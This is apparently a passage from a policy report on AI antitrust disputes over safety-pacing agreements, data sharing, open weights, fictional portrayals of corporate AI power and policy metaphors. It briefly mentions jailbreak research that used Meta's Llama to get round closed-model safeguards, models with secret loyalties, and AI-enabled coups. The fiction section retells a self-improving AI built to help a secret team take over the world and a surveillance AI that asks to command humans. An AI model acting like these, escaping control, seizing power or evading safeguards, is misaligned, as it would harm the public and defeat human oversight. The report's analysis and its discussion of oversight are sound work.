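- The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that they intended to coordinate anyway. The first inference is weak because a careful company would ask about the law before acting, and fewer companies would ask if courts punished them for it. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more because it refers to actual cooperation, but it does not establish whether the companies agreed to slow down or only discussed safety tests. Public support for the same idea does not necessarily amount to an agreement either. To win damages, the subscribers would also have to show that models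 improved more slowly than they otherwise would have, which is very hard to measure.

The plaintiffs allege that competitors replaced individual responsibility with a private pact. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But according to the racing model, a company may be unwilling to slow down alone, and a law that binds everyone could take years.

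In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. A unilateral delay like this carries little antitrust risk, but it leaves competitors free to continue.

### What antitrust experts and critics said

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow new AI capabilities for safety reasons needs special protection. According to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. The Chamber published the answers without names or a count, so they are useful as arguments but don't show how common each view is among antitrust experts.

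Several of the experts thought courts could use the "rule of reason", under which a judge weighs how an agreement helps and harms competition. Companies could also describe a plan to the Justice Department or the FTC in advance and ask for a letter stating whether the agency would object. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. Another thought a standard-setting organization would be sufficient, and at least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

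Antitrust law's rule of reason concerns competition, so a court may not be able to excuse an agreement between AI developers on the grounds that it saves lives. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers could argue that their case differs because safety tests improve the product, but this argument supports a joint test better than a general limit on progress. Guidance from the antitrust agencies would give only partial protection, since customers could still sue.

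The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the antitrust agencies are rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which date from 2000. The agencies could use the rewrite to be clearer about what they allow. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an antitrust waiver suggests.

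Politicians were divided over an AI antitrust exemption. Some senators tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the FTC, doubted that companies were sincere when they asked for safety rules and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

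The two requests may be consistent, since a company might want a temporary agreement until Congress passes a law. But the suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement that fixed everyone's rate of progress would help the leader keep its place, whatever its motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it down. He accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the companies regulate themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

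### Spreading power without spreading dangerous capabilities

The search-data sharing that US and EU authorities have ordered spreads few dangerous capabilities. Better search records can help a chatbot find a train timetable, but they do little to help it design a weapon, and the EU bars recipients from using them to train general-purpose models. For the same reasons, sharing them would do little to stop one developer from gaining an exclusive lead at the frontier. A general duty to share data would need exceptions for data about dangerous viruses or software flaws, which could spread dangerous capabilities.

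Vipra and Korinek suggested barring frontier developers, as a last resort, from exclusively owning or controlling essential training data. They also pointed to privacy laws that stop companies from using data for a new purpose without permission. These laws could stop a platform from training on old messages, but they would not give anyone else access to them. Complying with such laws also costs small companies more in proportion to their size.

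Open weights do much more to prevent exclusive access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no chief executive or president can take the model away from everyone else. However, criminals also keep access to it, and users can remove its safeguards. Vipra and Korinek described how researchers used Meta's published Llama model to find ways around the safeguards of closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Publishing weights therefore makes sense for models that have passed tests for dangerous abilities, but is much harder to justify for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

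The broad access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend is a compromise. A developer could let legislators, courts, several government agencies and independent researchers use its best model on the developer's own computers. These users could check claims made by the developer's leaders and defend themselves with the same capabilities, and the developer could still block a user who tried to build a weapon. The developer would keep some power, because it could also cut off a critic, but a contract or law that guaranteed access would help prevent that.

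Outside evaluators can tell others what a company is doing without giving them its models. They could look for secret loyalties, examine how executives use internal models and check whether a company keeps its safety promises. In the two-team race, this would make it harder for one side to agree to complete safety and secretly choose a safety level of 0.8. But teams in that race may take more risks when they know they are behind, which is a reason for evaluators to be careful about publishing how capable each company's models are. Evaluators also can't stop a company that ignores them unless they can report to someone with legal power.

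Governments have that power, and a law that applies to every developer removes the need for a private agreement. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for legislation in Amodei's second essay, including risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

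Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. That criticism has some merit, because the fixed cost of a test is hardest for small developers to afford. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring tests only for models above a set level of capability or computing power, and by funding the tests with a fee based on revenue. A small developer with a dangerous model would still have to pass the tests.

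Public oversight could also give the government too much power. A president who controlled the only AI regulator might use it to get exclusive access to the best models, which is one of the paths to a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Congress could guard against this by giving the regulator an independent budget, requiring it to report to both parties and letting courts review its orders. Congress could also forbid the regulator from giving any single official private use of the models it tests.

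## How fiction and public argument portray corporate control of data and AI

Novelists and screenwriters were imagining companies that grow too powerful through data or AI years before anyone ordered Google to share its search records. Four well-known works, all older than ChatGPT, give different accounts of where such power comes from:

- *Ex Machina* (2014) is a film written and directed by Alex Garland. Nathan, the founder of a search company called Blue Book, secretly builds a humanlike robot, Ava, and invites an employee named Caleb to test her.
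- *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) is a US television series created by Jonathan Nolan. A private company, Decima, tries to switch on an AI called Samaritan that can track everyone in the country.
- *The Circle* (2013) is a novel by Dave Eggers. Mae Holland, a young graduate, rises through a company that has absorbed most of the internet's social and search services.
- "The Tale of the Omega Team" is the story that opens *Life 3.0* (2017), a non-fiction book by the physicist Max Tegmark. A secret team inside a company builds an AI that can improve itself.

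| Work | Who holds the data | How it becomes AI capability | Who is shut out | What checks the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ex Machina* | Blue Book | Search queries shape Ava's mind, and phone recordings teach her faces and voices | The public, who don't know she exists | Nobody outside; Nathan's own robots kill him |
| *Person of Interest* | The US government | Live surveillance feeds let a finished AI find and follow people | The makers of a rival AI, who go into hiding | A senator's permission, which Decima gets by deception |
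| *The Circle* | The Circle | It mostly doesn't; people use the data to watch each other | Anyone who refuses to share | Politicians and a co-founder try and fail |
| The Omega Team | Nobody in particular; the team copies much of the web | The AI redesigns itself | Everyone outside the team | The team's own caution |

### Ex Machina: a mind made from search queries

In a scene transcribed in Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)*, Nathan explains how he built Ava. To teach her to read and copy facial expressions, he turned on the microphones and cameras of the world's phones and sent the recordings through his company, Blue Book. He based her mind on the company's search engine, because he saw that searches showed how people were thinking, while his competitors thought they showed what people were thinking.

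Search logs record how people react, and Google trained a ranking model partly on them, but chose not to pre-train its base Gemini models on click data. Queries are a poor substitute for books and articles because they are short and rarely contain reasoning. For example, the query "why is my bread so dense" describes a problem without giving the answer.

The phone recordings are closer to what developers use. One minute from each of two billion phones would come to about 33 million hours, and OpenAI reports training GPT-6 Astra on more than a million hours each of audio and video. The recording would be much harder to keep secret than Garland makes it look. An hour of video at a modest one megabit per second uses 450 megabytes, and many customers would have noticed the extra data on their phone bills.

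Nathan says the phone manufacturers knew but kept quiet because they were doing the same thing. Scraps from the Loft compares the scene to documentary footage and sees this shared guilt as typical of the technology industry. Real companies have been much more willing to accuse each other. Reddit sued Anthropic and Perplexity over scraping, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models, and Google's competitors testified against it in court.

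The film is more realistic about what a company can do with data on one person. Murphy points out in *Through the Looking Glass* that Nathan chose Caleb for the visit from profiles of Blue Book's employees, not in a random draw as Caleb first believes. Nathan picked him because he was lonely, had no close family and had a strong sense of right and wrong. Nathan also used Caleb's pornography searches when designing Ava, so that Caleb would be attracted to her. Before meeting her, Caleb has to sign an agreement that lets the company inspect his data in future.

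None of this requires advanced AI, and a search company already has many of the necessary records. However, Garland assumes the profile works almost perfectly. Murphy compares it with the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that allegedly acquired data on 87 million Facebook users, though only 270,000 had agreed to share theirs. The company later said the data was virtually useless for psychological profiling. Although it had an obvious reason to say so, holding people's data does not guarantee that a company can predict or manipulate them.

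Garland did not intend the film as an attack on data collection. He told Quartz, in *A search engine could become the first true artificial intelligence*, that he felt ambivalent about technology companies, which he compared to NASA in the 1960s. He said his subject was "just about power and accountability, and checks and balances". The search engine is partly a quick way to show the audience who Nathan is. Garland told Bloomenthal that running the world's biggest search engine immediately establishes that Nathan is very clever, so the actor also needed to look physically threatening.

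*Ex Machina* is more convincing as a story about lack of oversight than as one about control of data. Nathan answers to no board, regulator or colleague, and nobody outside his house knows that Ava exists. The danger would be much the same if he had trained her on public web pages.

### Person of Interest: an AI that needs the government's data

Decima has the opposite problem from Blue Book. It has obtained Samaritan, an AI project that the US government funded and then cancelled, but it cannot see what people are doing because the government controls the feeds from cameras, phones and computers. After a one-day trial in New York, Decima needs a senator to approve permanent access.

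Decima gets the senator's approval by frightening him. Its leader, John Greer, has secretly created a violent anti-surveillance group, and he frames it for a bombing. The senator then gives Samaritan the feeds. When the AI asks Greer for his commands, he asks what commands it has for the humans.

Jonathan Nolan's series *Person of Interest* distinguishes between using data to make an AI intelligent and using data to let it act on current information, two uses that public debate often confuses. Samaritan, an AI in the series, needs surveillance feeds only for the second, much as a chatbot uses grounding to answer questions about this morning's news. A company can therefore have a very capable model and still depend on somebody else's data to make it useful.

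The series is less accurate about who usually has the data. Companies hold most search records, private messages and office documents, and governments often have to request or buy them. Nolan also makes access depend on a single decision by one official. The European order on search data requires recipients to pass repeated outside audits. Such audits might fail, but Greer would have had to deceive many more people to get past them.

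### The Circle: disclosure as a social duty

Eggers shows a company gaining power with its users' enthusiastic help. The Circle gives everyone one account under their real name, which makes the internet more convenient and more polite. The company, whose slogans include "Privacy is theft", then sells tiny, cheap cameras that people put up everywhere. Politicians start wearing cameras all day to prove that they are honest, and those who refuse look as if they have something to hide.

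In Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle*, the company uses very little of the data it collects to build AI. Its power comes from millions of people watching each other and from the shame of being the only one who refuses. In one demonstration, Mae, an employee, asks the company's users to find a fugitive, and they do so within minutes. When she tries the same thing on Mercer, a former boyfriend who wants to be left alone, he dies while trying to escape the people and drones pursuing him.

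In the novel, each new form of sharing is voluntary at first, but refusing puts people at a greater disadvantage as others accept. Publishers face a similar problem with Google's AI answers, since a site that opts out alone gains little.

Eggers attributes more of the company's dominance to users' enthusiasm than the record of Google's rise supports. Google paid to be the default search engine, and most people never changed the setting, whether or not they were enthusiastic about Google. In the 2021 sequel, *The Every*, the company merges with a thinly disguised Amazon, so Eggers adds some commercial power to the social pressure.

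He also treats privacy only as something a powerful company wants to destroy. But Google's objection to sharing search data shows that privacy can also protect a powerful company, because strict privacy rules leave it as the only company with the full records. Such a company may want people to share all their information with it but keep that information from its rivals.

### The Omega Team: a secret lead without a data hoard

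Tegmark's story hardly depends on private data. The Omega Team gives its AI, Prometheus, a stored copy of much of the web but keeps it off the internet so it can't escape. Prometheus is especially good at designing better AI systems and quickly produces improved versions of itself.

The team needs money for computing power, so it has Prometheus write simpler programs that do small online jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. These programs run on servers rented from Amazon's cloud business, and Amazon does not notice. The team later sells films and new technology, buys influence over the news and politics, and eventually controls the world. Its members mean well and fear that someone worse would take over if they held back.

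Of the four stories, this one is closest to the non-fiction accounts of AI-enabled coups, in which a small group keeps its best AI to itself. It also fits the history of OpenAI and Anthropic, which reached the frontier without owning a search engine or social network. Tegmark, who campaigns on AI safety, uses the story to make readers ask which future they want and who should choose it.

The story mainly exaggerates the size of the lead, since no competitor comes close to Prometheus, whereas the leading real developers now have models of similar ability. The team also pays for its growth without selling access to its best model. OpenAI and Anthropic have needed outside investors, cloud suppliers and paying customers, all of whom learn something about what the two companies are building. A very fast acceleration in AI research could remove both differences, so the story is less far-fetched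 than it was in 2017.

### Contracts and regulators in the four stories

Licensing plays almost no part in these plots. Nobody sells an archive to an AI developer, as Reddit did, or sues over pirated books. The Omega Team rents servers, but it has nothing like Anthropic's long-term spending commitments to cloud companies. A reader who knew only these stories would expect a data owner to use its records or hide them, not charge others for access.

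Officials do badly in all four stories. They are absent from Nathan's house, and Greer deceives them. In *The Circle*, material found on a senator's computer ruins her after she calls for the company to be investigated as a monopoly, and Mercer suspects the company was behind it. Real regulators have been slow, and Google is still challenging their orders in court. But Judge Mehta ruled against Google, one of the world's richest companies, and the European Commission made WhatsApp readmit competing chatbots for free.

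The stories depend on a person with a plan. Much of the control described in court records comes from less dramatic things, such as a preset search engine, a limit of 15 messages per request or a rule that deletes rare queries. These are hard to film and each can look reasonable by itself, so people who expect a villain like Nathan may overlook them.

No study appears to have tested whether any of these works changes people's views on AI policy. A good experiment would randomly assign people to watch *Ex Machina* or a film with no technology company in it, then ask them about a specific proposal, such as making Google share search data. Asking again several months later would show whether any effect lasted. Random assignment matters because people who already distrust technology companies may be more likely to choose to watch the film, which could bias a survey of its fans. *Ex Machina* earned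 more than $38 million in cinemas, so many people saw it, but earnings don't show whether it changed their views.

### "The new oil", "moat" and "gatekeeper"

Three metaphors appear constantly in arguments about data and AI, and each came from another subject.

"Data is the new oil" is usually credited to Clive Humby, a British mathematician who helped create Tesco's supermarket loyalty card and used the phrase in 2006. He meant partly that data, like crude oil, is worth little until somebody refines it. Nathan makes a similar comparison in *Ex Machina* when he says that the first search engines were like striking oil before anyone had invented the internal combustion engine.

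The part about refining is accurate. Better filtering of public web pages has improved models a great deal, and a company with a huge archive and poor engineers may get little from it. The rest of the comparison is misleading:

- Burning a barrel of oil uses it up, but many developers can train on the same article.
- The hundredth barrel contains as much energy as the first, while each extra trillion tokens usually helps a model less than the one before.
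- One barrel can replace another of the same grade. A common search query cannot replace a rare one.
- Oil keeps for millions of years, but a record of yesterday's news searches soon loses much of its value.

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a US research group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, has another objection to comparing data to oil. In the institute's *This Is Where the Data to Build AI Comes From*, she argues that data is not a "naturally occurring resource" and that particular processes create it. This matters for policy because an oilfield stays where it is however its owner treats people, while the supply of new data depends on people continuing to produce it. Programmers, for example, posted less on Stack Overflow once ChatGPT could answer their questions. The metaphor also makes it easy to assume that whoever collects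 data owns it, even when other people wrote it.

"Moat" comes from the investor Warren Buffett, who in 1986 described the low costs of the insurer GEICO as a kind of moat around a valuable business. A wide moat makes it hard for competitors to take a company's customers, which is good for investors but may worry a competition authority. AI companies began using the word widely after May 2023, when a Google engineer argued in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, because developers of open models were catching up.

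The memo was largely right that open models could catch up, since the best open-weight models now trail the closed ones by only months. Interaction data is the most plausible moat. But calling an advantage a "moat" makes it sound like a fixed feature of the business and hides how the company got it. Google's lead in search data, for example, came partly from good engineering and partly from illegal contracts, and only the contracts gave a court grounds to intervene.

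The term "gatekeeper" comes from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who in the 1940s studied how food reaches the family table and used the word for the people who decided what to buy or cook. Researchers soon applied it to newspaper editors, who choose which stories readers see. The EU's Digital Markets Act later gave it a legal definition.

The gatekeeper metaphor is the most accurate of the three because it draws attention to somebody's decision about who gets access and on what terms. It fits Google's control of Android and Meta's control of WhatsApp well. It fits pre-training less well, since a developer can usually find text elsewhere if one website refuses access. Calling every owner of a useful dataset a gatekeeper makes a small publisher sound as powerful as Google.

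### Campaigners' case against the industry

The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a prominent statement of the campaigners' view, argues that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in large technology companies. It urges people to ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society instead of whether ChatGPT is useful. It also argues that powerful organizations mainly use AI on other people, for example to decide who gets a job or a loan, and that those people often can't refuse or appeal.

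They also question why the industry builds ever larger models. Large technology companies control most of the data and computing power, so they benefit from the belief that bigger models are better. This is a fair reason to be wary of their motives, but it does not make the belief false. Developers without a platform of their own have also found that larger training runs produce better models.

The institute's emphasis has changed over time. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute named three advantages of the large companies, which were data, computing power and their standing as national assets. Two years later, it put more weight on cloud services and access to customers. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of *Artificial Power*, sets out how these companies could profit whatever happens:

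1. If AI stays expensive to run, developers have to rent scarce chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.
2. If AI becomes cheap, people use more of it, and the same companies can add it to products that millions of people already have.
3. If demand collapses, they can use some of their data centres for other work and cancel some leases, while electricity customers may have to pay for power stations that nobody needs.

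As evidence for the second step, the AI Now Institute notes that after DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by nearly 17% in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. One day of trading is weak evidence, and Anthropic's later reliance on cloud companies' marketplaces for nearly half its revenue is better support. Still, an argument in which every outcome helps the same companies is hard to test, and it doesn't show which company would gain or by how much.

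Some claims in *Artificial Power* have not held up. Brennan and colleagues called AI a bubble and an unproven technology with little market demand, and wrote that no profitable uses existed or were on the horizon. Anthropic, valued at $61.5 billion when the report came out, took in about $16 billion in the first half of 2026 and was worth more than $1 trillion when it went public that November. This revenue doesn't establish that Anthropic is profitable, and its share price could fall, but there is clearly demand for AI.

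The AI Now Institute called Google's ability to put Gemini in front of its search users an "unbeatable advantage". OpenAI's interest in buying Chrome shows that being able to reach people is valuable, but at the end of 2025 people still used ChatGPT far more than Gemini.

Other campaigners still focus on data. Tech Policy Press's *Dismantling AI Data Monopolies Before It's Too Late* argues that the race for data entrenches the largest companies, whether they collect it from people or generate it themselves. The evidence for this is much stronger for search logs and workplace records than for ordinary web text.

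Religious leaders have joined the debate too. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) announced a letter on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. The Pope signed the letter on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, on workers' rights and employers' duties. The choice of date links AI to an old argument about economic power, but it is not in itself a position on whether private companies should control data.

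### How companies describe their own position

Companies rarely describe themselves as powerful. Microsoft has said that language models are becoming a commodity, a product that many suppliers sell in much the same form. It advises customers to focus on connecting models to their own data and ways of working. The AI Now Institute points out that this advice suits Microsoft, because much of that data and work is already in software Microsoft sells.

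Both points can be true. If several good models are available, no developer can charge much more than the others, and customers benefit. The advantage then moves to whoever controls the office software, the phone or the cloud. "Commodity" therefore reasonably describes competition between models, but it doesn't cover competition in the products around them.

When someone asks for access, companies tend to talk about safety instead, as in Google's privacy objection and Anthropic's warning about copied models. Independent defenders of the industry, such as Abbott, rely more on the economic argument that data is rarely indispensable.

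The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments because they are judging different things. A campaigner who sees an employer use AI to monitor workers does not care whether the employer had three suppliers to choose from. An economist who sees prices falling may conclude that the market is working, even if the workers had no say. More competition between developers would help the employer get a better price, but the workers would need employment or privacy law to protect them.
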